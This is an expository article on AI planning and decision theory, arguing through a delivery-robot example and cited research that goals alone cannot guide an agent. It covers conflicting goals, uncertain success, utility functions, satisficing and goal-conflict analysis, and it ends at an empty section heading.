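# Why a single goal is not enough to guide an agent: conflicting goals, uncertain success and sequences of choices as reasons for utility functions

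## Goals, preferences and utility functions

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program. The designer of an artificial agent has to give it something to aim for, and the two standard ways are goals and utility functions. A goal is a condition that an outcome either meets or fails to meet. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. Goals are the traditional tool of automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions. Utility functions come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, and are much more demanding to write.

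Goals have three limitations that lead designers to use utility functions. When goals conflict, a list of them doesn't specify which one to give up. When success is uncertain, a goal provides no way to weigh the chance of success against its value. And when an agent makes a sequence of choices, a test of the final state leaves out what happens along the way.

### The classical planning problem

For example, a delivery robot in an office building is in the mail room at 14:00, beside a parcel that must reach an office in the far wing by 15:00. Its battery is at 60 percent. The robot can drive over a steep ramp, which takes 20 minutes and uses 50 percentage points of charge, or go around by level corridors, which takes 45 minutes and uses 25 points.

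Planning researchers would write this down as a classical planning problem, made up of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal condition:

P = ⟨s₀, A, G⟩

Here s₀ is the initial state, A is the set of actions, and G is the set of states that meet the goal (parcel in the office, clock no later than 15:00). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which change the state. In *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) write the effects as facts to delete and facts to add. For example, putting the parcel down in the office deletes "the robot is holding the parcel" and adds "the parcel is in the office". A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that the planner fixes in advance. It solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state is in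 G.

*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) traces this framework to STRIPS, a 1971 planning system, and still sets up its own problems in nearly the same form. Classical planning makes strong assumptions, which *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) lists: the environment is discrete (its states are separate and countable), deterministic (each action has exactly one result) and fully observable (the agent can see everything relevant). Under those assumptions, the robot could carry out its plan without observing its surroundings along the way.

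Both routes get the parcel there before 15:00, so they satisfy the goal equally well, but one leaves the robot with 10 percent of its charge and the other with 35. Chen and colleagues distinguish satisficing planning, which accepts any plan, from optimal planning, which looks for the shortest. Looking for the shortest plan doesn't help here, because both have three actions (pick up, drive, put down). In a small example of theirs, a robot has to bring a cake in from the backyard while a dog sits in the kitchen. Their method works backward from the goal to find out which facts matter, and it leaves out the dog because the goal is only about the cake. That keeps the problem small, which is much of the appeal of goals. In the delivery problem, the same method would leave out the charge remaining at the end, even if someone needs the robot at 15:30.

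Suppose the parcel doesn't turn up until 14:50. It would reach its destination at 15:10 by the ramp and at 15:35 by the corridors. Neither plan meets the goal, so the planner can only report failure. The person waiting would rather have the parcel ten minutes late than thirty-five, and thirty-five minutes late than tomorrow, but all three count equally as failures under the goal.

Planners can partly remedy this by giving each action a cost. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th ed., Russell and Norvig, 2020) defines an optimal solution as one with the lowest total cost. The ramp is optimal if cost means minutes, and the corridors are optimal if it means charge. But a designer who chooses either measure goes beyond the goal, because the choice determines which successes are better than others. Such a cost also ranks only the plans that succeed, so at 14:50 there is still nothing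 for it to rank.

### Outcomes, preferences and expected utility

Getting further takes a fuller description of results. An outcome is everything the agent cares about in how things turn out, including the path taken and the resources spent. For the robot, two attributes may do:

o = (delivery time, charge left)

The ramp then leads to (14:20, 10%) and the corridors to (14:45, 35%). In *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Wellman and Doyle (1992) let an outcome be either the final state or a whole history of states. They require only that the set of outcomes distinguish all the consequences that the agent cares about and may affect. If noise from the ramp disturbs a meeting and somebody minds, the pair above is too coarse because it leaves out the noise.

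A preference order ranks outcomes from better to worse:

o₁ ≽ o₂, meaning that o₁ is at least as good as o₂

Wellman and Doyle require the preference order to be complete, so that any two outcomes are comparable, and transitive, so that the comparisons never form a cycle. If the recipient is in a hurry, for example, the robot's owner ranks the quick delivery via the ramp first, the slow one through the corridors second, and a robot stuck on the ramp with the parcel last.

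A value function turns such a ranking into numbers:

v(o₁) ≥ v(o₂) exactly when o₁ ≽ o₂

The numbers show only how the outcomes rank. The robot's three outcomes could be assigned 100, 85 and 0, or equally well 100, 95 and 0, or 3, 2 and 1. *Preference*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, calls preferences ordinal when only the order matters, and cardinal when the magnitudes matter too.

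Magnitudes start to count once chance comes in. Suppose the robot stalls on the ramp one trip in ten. Sending it that way no longer settles the outcome; it settles a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, write it like this:

L = [p₁ : o₁, …, pₖ : oₖ], with probabilities that add up to 1

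The ramp is the lottery [0.9 : quick delivery, 0.1 : stuck]. The corridors, where nothing goes wrong, are a lottery with a single outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

A utility function is an assignment of numbers u for which these sums reproduce the ranking of lotteries:

EU(L) ≥ EU(M) exactly when L ≽ M

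If a successful ramp trip, the corridors and a stuck robot have utilities of 100, 85 and 0, the ramp's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, which is higher than the corridors' 85. If the corridors' utility is 95 instead, they are the better choice. Both sets of numbers rank the three outcomes identically, so they are interchangeable as value functions. As utility functions they differ, because an owner with the first set would accept a one-in-ten risk of a stuck robot to save 25 minutes and an owner with the second would not.

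Wellman and Doyle state that, under certainty, any transformation of a utility function that keeps the order of its values also keeps the agent's decisions. Under uncertainty, only a positive linear transformation, au + b with a greater than 0, is sure to do so. For example, doubling the first owner's utilities and adding 10 gives the ramp 190 and the corridors 180, which leaves the choice unchanged. Like many writers, Wellman and Doyle use "utility function" in both settings, which can lead people to average numbers that only represent a ranking. Not every ranking of lotteries can be represented by a utility function; the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which this is possible.

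That leaves the thing the agent chooses. A plan lists its actions in advance, while a policy is a rule that names an action for every situation the agent may reach:

π(s) = a

With a plan, the robot heads for the ramp whatever its charge, while a policy lets it turn back at the foot of the ramp and take the corridors if its charge has fallen below 50 percent. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the example of a driver crossing Romania, who can follow a fixed route as long as the map is right and every turn works out. Otherwise, the driver needs a strategy that branches, for instance at a sign that the road is closed.

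### Goal-based and utility-based agents

Russell and Norvig (1995) make the case against relying on goals alone in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Their example is an automated taxi, and they work up to utility through simpler designs. A reflex agent brakes when it sees brake lights. Adding memory lets it keep track of cars it cannot currently see. A goal-based agent also has a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination, and works out which actions lead there. Russell and Norvig credit this design with flexibility, because a goal-based taxi needs only a new destination to produce new behavior, whereas the reflex taxi needs new rules for every turn.

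Russell and Norvig argue that a goal is not enough to guide a taxi because many routes reach the destination, and some are quicker, safer, more reliable or cheaper than others. Goals provide only "a crude distinction between 'happy' and 'unhappy' states", whereas a utility function maps each state to a real number. They describe two kinds of case in which utility functions allow rational decisions and goals are inadequate. When goals conflict, as when a taxi cannot be both as fast and as safe as possible, the utility function specifies the trade-off. When an agent could aim for several goals but is not certain to achieve any of them, utility lets it weigh the likelihood of success against the importance of each goal.

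The remaining limitation, about sequences of choices, comes from a footnote. The text says that utility maps a state to a number, and the footnote adds "or sequence of states" for measuring the agent's utility over the long run. Russell and Norvig do not build a third argument on this footnote, but it could support one. If a whole sequence can have a utility, the robot's owner can give a lower score to a month in which every parcel arrived on time but the battery wore out.

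They also concede that an agent with a goal can act as soon as it finds an action that satisfies the goal, while an agent with an explicit utility function may have to compare several courses of action first. They add that in some cases one can translate a utility function into a set of goals that leads to the same decisions.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* keeps the argument but changes some of the wording. It now calls the distinction that goals provide a "crude binary distinction". It says that goals alone are "not enough" for high-quality behavior "in most environments", where the 1995 edition said "not really enough". The cases of conflicting goals and uncertain success are almost word for word the same. The footnote on sequences is gone, and the main text now covers them. It explains that the performance measure, the outside standard by which a designer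 judges the agent, scores sequences of states, and that the utility function is essentially the agent's internal copy of that measure. The passage no longer includes the remark about translating utility into goals, and it adds a warning that all of this assumes the designer can specify the utility function correctly.

### From aspiration levels to decision-theoretic planning

The two-valued view of success is older than STRIPS. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed it as a simplification for choosers who cannot do all the calculations that the full theory of rational choice requires. Outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the boundary between them is the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000 and then treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory. Simon noted that there may be no satisfactory option, or more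 than one. The delivery robot had none at 14:50 and more than one at 14:00. In a draft, Simon (1953) suggested solving these problems by letting the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A robot built this way would relax its deadline to 15:15 and take the ramp, whereas the goal in a classical planning problem stays as the designer set it.

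Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, brought utility into planning using a standard puzzle in which a hungry monkey is in a room with a movable box and bananas hanging out of reach. The plan is to walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb up and eat. If there are four boxes, a symbolic planner can produce four such plans, and the goal gives it no reason to prefer any of them. Feldman and Sproull gave eating a utility of 200 and every step a negative utility: minus 20 for climbing, minus 5 for consuming the bananas, and amounts for walking and pushing that depend on where the box is. Adding these up shows which box is best, and a different box is best if pushing lowers utility no more than walking does.

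They then supposed that some boxes are cardboard and will not hold the monkey. If p is the probability that a box is wooden, the plan is worth

EU = C(walk) + C(push) + C(climb) + p × (C(eat) + 200) + (1 − p) × U(give up)

where each C is the negative utility of a step and U(give up) is the utility of abandoning the meal. In their layout, a box that had lost on cost becomes the better choice once its probability of being wooden exceeds the favorite's by more than 0.11. The problem solvers of the time, they pointed out, had no means of expressing such a trade of cost against reliability. They were also careful about what the method delivers, which is good strategies and no guarantee of good outcomes.

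By the early 1990s, according to Wellman and Doyle, builders of practical planners commonly supplemented goals with ad hoc numbers, such as achievement values for goals, costs for actions, and penalties for ending up some distance from the target. These numbers could work well enough in a given system, but they typically had no precise meaning, so nobody could tell whether they would work for another problem. Researchers in decision-theoretic planning aimed to replace them with probabilities and utilities. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of the decade's work by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), describes the field's aim as finding courses of action with high expected utility, whereas the older aim was to find a plan guaranteed to reach a goal.

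Their example is also an office robot. It fetches mail, brings coffee and tidies a lab, and when it tries to move, it might stay where it is one time in ten. Mail keeps arriving and the lab keeps getting messy, so no single final state would count as being done. They model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Classical planning is the special case with a goal, no randomness and complete knowledge. They leave it to the designer to define good performance, which might mean maximizing a numerical objective, guaranteeing a goal, or reaching one with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disaster.

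## How to tell whether a goal is enough

A goal is much easier to write than a utility function, so a designer should first check whether a goal would lead the agent to the same choices. When plans can fail, an agent with a goal can pick the plan most likely to achieve it. According to *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998), this rule always agrees with maximizing expected utility if and only if utility takes just two values, a high one for every success and a low one for every failure.

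### The two-value condition

Let p be a plan's chance of success, H the utility of every success and L the utility of every failure. Then

EU = pH + (1 − p)L = L + p(H − L)

H and L are the same for all plans, and H is greater than L, so the plan with the highest p also has the highest expected utility.

To see how the agreement breaks down, suppose that some successes are worth 1 and others 0.6, while failure is worth 0. Plan A has a 90 percent chance of the poorer success, and plan B has an 80 percent chance of the better one:

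EU(A) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

EU(B) = 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

An agent that maximizes its chance of success picks A, which is a much worse plan than B. B would be better as long as its chance of success was above 54 percent. If A's success is worth b instead of 0.6, B is better whenever its chance of success is more than b times A's. So for any b below 1, a plan could be less likely to succeed than A and still be better.

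A goal is also not enough when some failures are worse than others. Suppose success has a utility of 1, a mild failure 0.5 and a serious failure 0. A plan that succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise fails seriously has an expected utility of 0.80. A plan that succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise fails mildly has an expected utility of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so it is the better choice even though it is less likely to achieve the goal.

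The condition is demanding because it guarantees agreement for any pair of plans. A goal can also give the right answer by luck. The delivery robot has a 90 percent chance of meeting its deadline by the ramp and is certain to meet it by the corridors, so if it considers only the goal, it takes the corridors. That suits an owner who gives the corridors a utility of 95, against an expected 90 for the ramp, but not an owner who gives them 85.

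A goal may be enough to guide an agent if all successes have nearly the same utility and all failures do too. Suppose that every success is worth between 0.95 and 1, and every failure between 0 and 0.02. A plan with a 90 percent chance of success is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and a plan with an 80 percent chance is worth at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.804. Choosing the plan more likely to succeed is right here, though it might not be if the chances were 90 and 88 percent. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, discuss earlier work in which Haddawy and Hanks set bounds of this kind. They object that when an agent has several objectives, other features of the outcome can push its utility outside any fixed bounds. For example, a robot that delivers a parcel on time but knocks over a visitor on the way has achieved its goal, but the outcome is worth less than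 0.95.

Bordley and LiCalzi found a way to describe any bounded utility function of a single attribute in terms of success and failure. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, let the target itself be uncertain. The utility of an outcome is then the probability that it will turn out to be good enough:

u(o) = P(o meets the target)

For example, suppose nobody knows exactly when the recipient needs the parcel. Arriving at 14:20 is certainly early enough, and arriving at 14:45 has an 85 percent chance of being early enough. The robot has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time if it takes the ramp and an 85 percent chance if it takes the corridors. These probabilities are the expected utilities of the owner who prefers the ramp, divided by 100.

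Bordley and LiCalzi prove that if an agent's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, nobody can tell from those choices whether it is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. The proof assumes that the target is statistically independent of the outcome, which would be false if, say, the busy afternoons that slow the robot down also make the recipient need the parcel sooner. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* adds that the equivalence doesn't always hold when outcomes have several attributes. Bordley and LiCalzi recommend targets partly because people find them natural to think about and easy to monitor. But an uncertain target isn't a goal in the ordinary sense, since the designer still has to supply a number for every outcome.

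### Four questions for the designer

Haddawy and Hanks list several things that a simple goal cannot express, including deadlines, partial success and the cost of getting there. A designer can turn their list into four questions:

1. Are all successes equally good?
2. Are all failures equally bad?
3. Does it matter how the agent gets there, or what it uses up on the way?
4. Does anything matter after the agent has finished?

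A goal is enough if the answers are yes, yes, no and no. The questions about success and failure cover everything in principle, because an outcome includes the path taken and the resources spent. But people who imagine success tend to picture only the final state, so it helps to ask about the path and the resources separately.

A goal is enough for a chess problem such as "White to play and mate in three". Any line that forces mate in three solves it, and a line that mates in four is as wrong as one that loses. Sacrificing the queen doesn't make a solution worse, and the game ends at mate, so there are no later moves to consider.

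Winning is usually not enough as a goal in a tournament game, because a draw is worth half a point and a loss is worth nothing. Suppose a sharp move wins half the time and loses half the time, while a quiet move wins 40 percent of the time and draws the rest. The sharp move has the better chance of winning, but it earns 0.5 points on average and the quiet move earns 0.7. If the player needs a win in the last round to take the title, a draw is as bad as a loss, and the goal of winning is enough. Wellman and Doyle similarly point out that treating chess as a matter of winning or not winning ignores draws and the importance of each game within a match.

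The answers to all four questions show that a goal is not enough for the delivery robot. Its owner prefers early deliveries to late ones, would rather get a parcel ten minutes late than tomorrow, cares about the battery, and may need the robot again at 15:30. A goal is not enough for many simple errands either. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, someone requests three books from the library but still wants the other two if one is out. Under the goal "bring all three", coming back with two books is no better than coming back with none.

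A goal can be enough even when the path matters, because the designer may be able to include requirements for the path in the goal. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of keeping a temperature between 65 and 75 degrees throughout the working day, which is a condition the day either meets or doesn't. This goal is enough if one minute at 76 degrees is as bad as an afternoon at 90, as it might be for a batch of vaccine that the pharmacist must throw away in either case. It isn't enough for an office, where the afternoon at 90 would be worse.

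### Goals as preferences, other things being equal

Most things people call goals fail at least one of the four questions. Hardly anyone would have a goal if that meant preferring every success to every failure. For example, the hungry monkey has the goal of getting bananas, but Wellman and Doyle point out that outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without.

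*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves that this strict reading also leaves no room for trade-offs between goals. Suppose the robot's owner considers every outcome with a punctual parcel at least as good as every outcome with a late one, and every outcome with a charged battery at least as good as every outcome with a flat one. The owner then has to be indifferent between a punctual parcel with a flat battery and a late parcel with a charged battery, because the parcel goal makes the first at least as good as the second and the battery goal makes the second at least as good as the first. However many independent goals there are, the same reasoning leaves only three grades of outcome: all goals met, some met and none met.

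Wellman and Doyle's solution is to compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. Split the description of an outcome into g, which records whether some condition holds, and r, which covers everything else. The condition is a goal if

(g, r) ≽ (not g, r) for every r that is possible both with g and without it

Bananas are a goal for the monkey if, for any given amount of effort, number of slips and so on, having them is at least as good as not having them. They are a strict goal if having them is better in at least one of these cases. Under this definition, an outcome with bananas and a broken leg can still be worse than one with neither.

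Under this definition, whether something is a goal can depend on how the designer describes the outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, someone cares about wearing a raincoat, being out in the rain and having a dog without fleas. Other things being equal, this person prefers to stay out of the rain and to have a dog without fleas. The person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and to go without one otherwise. With those three conditions as the attributes, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because which one the person prefers depends on whether they are out in the rain.

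Now drop "out in the rain" and use two odder attributes in its place, "raincoat on and not in the rain" and "raincoat off and not in the rain". Leaving the dog aside, the possible situations are:

| Situation | Raincoat on | Raincoat on and not in the rain | Raincoat off and not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain, raincoat on | yes | no | no |
| In the rain, raincoat off | no | no | no |
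| Not in the rain, raincoat on | yes | yes | no |
| Not in the rain, raincoat off | no | no | yes |

In the rain, taking off the raincoat changes only the "raincoat on" column. Out of the rain, it changes all three columns, so the other attributes can't be held constant. That leaves only the comparisons in the rain, which makes wearing a raincoat a goal, even though the person's preferences have not changed.

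Wellman and Doyle prove a result that protects against this. If a condition is a goal under a description that allows every combination of attribute values, it is a goal under every other description. The odd description doesn't allow every combination, because nobody can have a raincoat off while wearing it out of the rain. So designers should test their goals using attributes that can vary independently. If a goal fails the test, as the raincoat goal does, they can write the exception into it ("not in the rain without a raincoat"), apply it only when it is relevant, or replace it with the reason behind it, in this case staying dry.

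### What a set of goals leaves open

When goals are preferences of this kind, a set of them ranks one outcome at least as high as another only if the first meets every goal that the second meets and the two are otherwise the same. Suppose the robot has to deliver by 15:00 and finish with at least 30 percent charge. Meeting both goals is at least as good as meeting one, and meeting one is at least as good as meeting neither. The goals don't determine whether a punctual delivery with a low battery is better than a late one with a high battery. Wellman and Doyle prove that, if the attributes can vary independently, no further rankings follow from the goals. They rank two outcomes only when every preference order compatible with them would rank those outcomes the same way.

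The gaps grow quickly as the designer adds goals. Two goals can be met or missed in four combinations, which make six pairs, and the goals determine which combination is better in five of them. Ten goals have 1,024 combinations, and the goals determine which is better in only about 11 percent of the pairs.

Even these figures hold only if everything else is equal, and it rarely is. The corridors meet both of the robot's goals and the ramp meets only the deadline, but the parcel arrives 25 minutes sooner by the ramp. Neither goal covers how early the parcel arrives, so the goals don't rank the two routes, and an owner in a hurry could reasonably prefer the ramp. Wellman and Doyle conclude that a designer who wants the agent to have a unique rational choice must add information about how strongly it prefers each goal and how the goals interact.

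A different problem arises when a planner splits a joint goal into subgoals, which is a standard technique. Doyle and colleagues give an abstract ranking of four outcomes for which this goes wrong, and changing jobs fits it well. Someone wants to leave an old job and start a new one, and ranks the possibilities like this:

leave and start ≻ neither ≻ start without leaving ≻ leave without starting

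Leaving the old job and starting the new one together form a goal, but neither is a goal on its own. The person would rather stay than leave without a new job, and would rather not start the new job if that meant working both. A planner that treated leaving as a separate goal might submit the resignation even after the new offer had fallen through, which would leave the person with no job, the worst of the four outcomes. Splitting the goal is risky when one half can fail, but harmless when every action is certain to work, because a complete plan then achieves both halves. Haddawy and Hanks instead keep such conditions together as interacting parts of a single goal, as with a truck that someone needs both fueled and loaded by 7 a.m.

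### Why planners use goals

Despite these limitations, planning researchers in the 1990s mostly relied on simple goals. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 AI Planning Systems conferences and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify. In 55 of them, success depended only on whether the goal held at the end of the plan. Eight of the other twelve used extended goals similar to those Haddawy and Hanks propose. These figures cover only a period when, as they note, work on planning with Markov decision processes was still emerging.

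Goals are attractive partly because they are easy to communicate. "Parcel in the far wing by 15:00" is a complete instruction, whereas a utility function for the same errand would have to cover every combination of arrival time and remaining charge. Haddawy and Hanks add that goals make it easier to search for a plan in two ways. A goal identifies which facts and actions are relevant, and it sets a horizon beyond which the planner can stop looking ahead.

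The robot's errand shows how a goal guides the search. The goal is to have the parcel in the office, and putting it down there achieves that. To do so, the robot has to be holding the parcel and be in the office, so it has to pick the parcel up and drive over. That completes the plan, and the planner never has to consider the printer or the elevators.

An agent's preferences could instead come as a black box that takes two finished outcomes and returns the better one. Haddawy and Hanks explain that the agent's planner could then only propose two complete plans, work out everything that might result from each, discard the worse plan and start again. It would learn nothing about how to improve a plan, and it couldn't tell how good a plan was until the plan was complete. Wellman and Doyle criticize goals as a basis for choice but agree that they are useful for search. They add that a goal makes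 it easy to check when to stop, and that adopting a goal, unlike having a preference, involves some commitment to pursuing it.

### Satisficing

Simon's defense of two-valued success adds that the calculations are not the only obstacle, because people often don't have a utility function. Instead, they satisfice, which means they search until they find an option that meets their aspiration level, and take it. One objection is that a house seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. Simon replied in the 1955 paper that a seller may never have to choose between them. If offers come one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, the seller needs only an acceptance price.

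An appendix to the paper shows how to calculate the best acceptance price for a seller who wants the highest price on average. Each day, it equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing and then choosing well on later days. For example, suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take whatever offer comes on the third day. The third day is worth $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price on the second day is $15,000. The second day is then worth (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000 on average, so the seller should accept only $18,000 on the first day.

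Once the seller has this price, judging an offer is easy, but calculating the price requires knowing how likely every later offer is. Simon's seller doesn't know this, so he or she starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking sixteen moves ahead, eight for each player. There were about 10²⁴ legal sequences of those moves. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 of them in each case by looking only for clearly won positions and checking Black's replies.

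Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, applies the same thinking to people who use utility functions. A decision maker can look for a satisfactory solution to a realistic problem or the best solution to a simplified one, and neither approach is better in general. In one project, Simon and colleagues wanted to smooth a factory's production without holding too much stock. They assumed all costs were quadratic, because the best decision rule is then linear and requires only average forecasts of sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory and at best satisfactory for the real one. So replacing a goal with a utility function is no improvement if the designer has to leave out most of what matters to make the function computable.

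Wellman and Doyle reply that a goal is best seen as a useful approximation to preferences. An aspiration level marks a satisfactory level of utility, and one can tell whether that level is sensible only from the preferences behind it. They would keep utility theory to describe what the agent wants, and allow for limited computing power when designing the procedure it follows. Simon had accepted part of this in 1955, when he wrote that comparing the rationality of two decision procedures usually requires constructing a broader standard that covers both. The acceptance price is a good example because it is a simple threshold derived from an expected-value calculation.

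The remaining disagreement is about whether the preferences exist. Wellman and Doyle assume a complete ranking of outcomes, but Simon doubted that people have one. He recalled two officials who jointly ran Milwaukee's playgrounds in the 1930s and kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Economics textbooks recommended balancing the marginal return on each, but the officials couldn't measure the returns and had incompatible ideas of what a playground was for. They therefore had no agreed ranking of outcomes for a goal to approximate.

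When the probabilities are known, the evidence favors Wellman and Doyle. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey more than 60 years of research and report that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing under risk. They treat uncertainty separately.

### Keeping the goal inside the utility function

A designer who needs a utility function can keep much of what makes goals useful for search. *Utility-Directed Planning* (Williamson and Hanks, 1994) presents a planner called PYRRHUS whose utility function is built around goals, with values that decline after a deadline and a separate term for the resources used. PYRRHUS works backward from the goal to find relevant actions, as a classical planner does, but it can't stop at the first plan that succeeds, because another plan might use fewer resources or finish sooner.

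PYRRHUS avoids examining every plan by calculating bounds on how good an unfinished plan could become. Suppose the robot already has a plan worth 70, and an unfinished plan can't deliver the parcel before 15:20, when even a perfect delivery would be worth only 55. The planner can then drop the unfinished plan and every way of completing it.

Haddawy and Hanks describe tests on 13 cargo-delivery problems, using six search rules developed for ordinary goal planning. The rules sped up the search for the best plan, generally by more than they sped up the search for any plan that reached the goal. Haddawy and Hanks explain that good rules quickly lead to a successful plan, which then serves as a high standard for eliminating others.

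Finding the best plan was sometimes harder and sometimes easier than finding any successful plan, depending on the numbers in the utility function. When the deadline was so early that every feasible plan would miss it, finding the best plan was significantly easier. When the deadline was so late that any plan without unnecessary steps would meet it, finding the best plan was consistently harder, presumably because the planner could no longer use lateness to rule out plans.

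These were small tests in a single simulated domain, and PYRRHUS assumes that the agent knows the initial state and that every action works as expected. Haddawy's DRIPS planner does not make that assumption. It starts with rough plans, such as "make two deliveries", calculates a range of expected utility for each, and fills in the details only for those that could still be best. On a medical problem with more than 6,000 possible plans, it eliminated 89 percent of them without evaluating them one by one.

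## Choosing which goals to pursue when not all can be met

When a planner fails to meet several goals together, the goals may be incompatible, or the planner may be taking the steps in a bad order. A designer should find out which before giving up any goal. If the order is the problem, the designer needs to improve the planner and doesn't have to decide which goal matters more.

### Conflicts that disappear when steps are interleaved

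The best-known false conflict is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle about three toy blocks. It comes from Sussman's (1973) thesis on HACKER, a program that got better at solving problems with practice. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goals are to have A on B and B on C, which makes a tower with A at the top. A robot can clear a block by removing whatever is on it, and can put one clear block on another.

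Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traces how STRIPS handles the puzzle. STRIPS plans as if it could achieve the goals one after the other. To get A on B, it clears A and puts A on B. To get B on C, it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first goal, so after putting B on C it has to put A back on B. The full plan takes five steps. Starting with the other goal is worse, because B goes onto C while C is still on A, and the robot has to dismantle the whole pile to reach A.

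The shortest plan has only three steps:

1. Clear A.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

The robot clears A so that it can put A on B, but it has to complete the other goal before it does so. A planner that finishes each goal before starting the next will never find this plan, whichever goal it starts with.

When HACKER detected that a step was undoing an earlier goal, it tried the goals in the opposite order. That order fails here too, so HACKER produced the same five steps as STRIPS. When Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, detected that clearing A undid "B on C", it moved "clear A" ahead of both goals and found the three-step plan in about two seconds.

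With blocks, a bad order only wastes steps. In another of Tate's examples, swapping the values of two computer registers, a bad order can lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Copying the second value into the first register erases the first value, and no later step can recover it. A planner that got stuck there might report that the two goals conflict, although copying one value to a spare register first makes the swap easy.

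In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) proved that finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. They traced the difficulty to a pattern they call a deadlock, rather than to interactions like Sussman's. On problems without deadlocks, a simple step-by-step method easily finds the shortest plan, even when one goal interferes with another.

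### Finding the goals that conflict

Most modern planners can interleave steps. If such a planner searches every possibility and finds no plan, the goals really do conflict, but the designer still doesn't know which ones.

Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy and three targets to visit. Visiting target A takes 8 units, and B and C take 5 each. All three would require 18 units, so the rover cannot meet all three goals.

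A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The rover has two such sets, {A, B} and {A, C}, which each need 13 units when the limit is 10. B and C together need exactly 10, so they don't conflict. The set of all three goals is unsolvable but not minimal, because dropping C still leaves A and B in conflict.

A minimal correction set is a set of goals the agent can drop to make the remaining goals achievable together, with no goal dropped unnecessarily. The rover can drop A, or it can drop both B and C. These two options follow from the conflicts, since the agent has to drop at least one goal from every unsolvable subset.

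To choose between these two corrections, the designer needs to know how much each goal is worth. If A is worth 10, B 7 and C 6, dropping A leaves goals worth 13, while dropping B and C leaves only 10. As long as every goal has a positive value and the values can be added together, the best selection is always what remains after one of the minimal corrections, because after a non-minimal correction the planner could restore a dropped goal and raise the total.

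*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of set to explain conflicts to people. Someone planning an evening might ask, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" A language model matches the question to one of six types, a planning algorithm computes the conflicts or corrections that answer it, and a language model puts the result into everyday words. The answer might be to cancel the children's sports match.

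Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. The 19 possible activities, each worth 1 to 3 points, had 224 minimal unsolvable subsets and 313 minimal correction sets. All the activities together were worth 37 points, but the best achievable total was 27. The 27-point selection they report leaves out six activities, including a drink with friends, one of only five worth 3 points.

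Of the participants, 66 could chat with the system, and 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers. Neither the planner nor the language models had access to the points, so the participants had to weigh the goals themselves. The chat group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten people in the chat group and nine in the template group reached 27 points. The chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than the template group did. People in the chat group who asked more questions tended to score higher, though perhaps only because the most motivated participants did both.

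Both groups received explanations of conflicts, so the study provides little evidence about how useful the explanations are, though an earlier study found them more effective than no explanations. Even with explanations, participants missed almost a quarter of the available points on average, which suggests that knowing the conflicts is not enough to choose goals well.

Explanations like these suit people who would rather pick from concrete options than assign a number to every goal. An agent that has to choose by itself needs a way to rank the options.

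### Choosing within a budget

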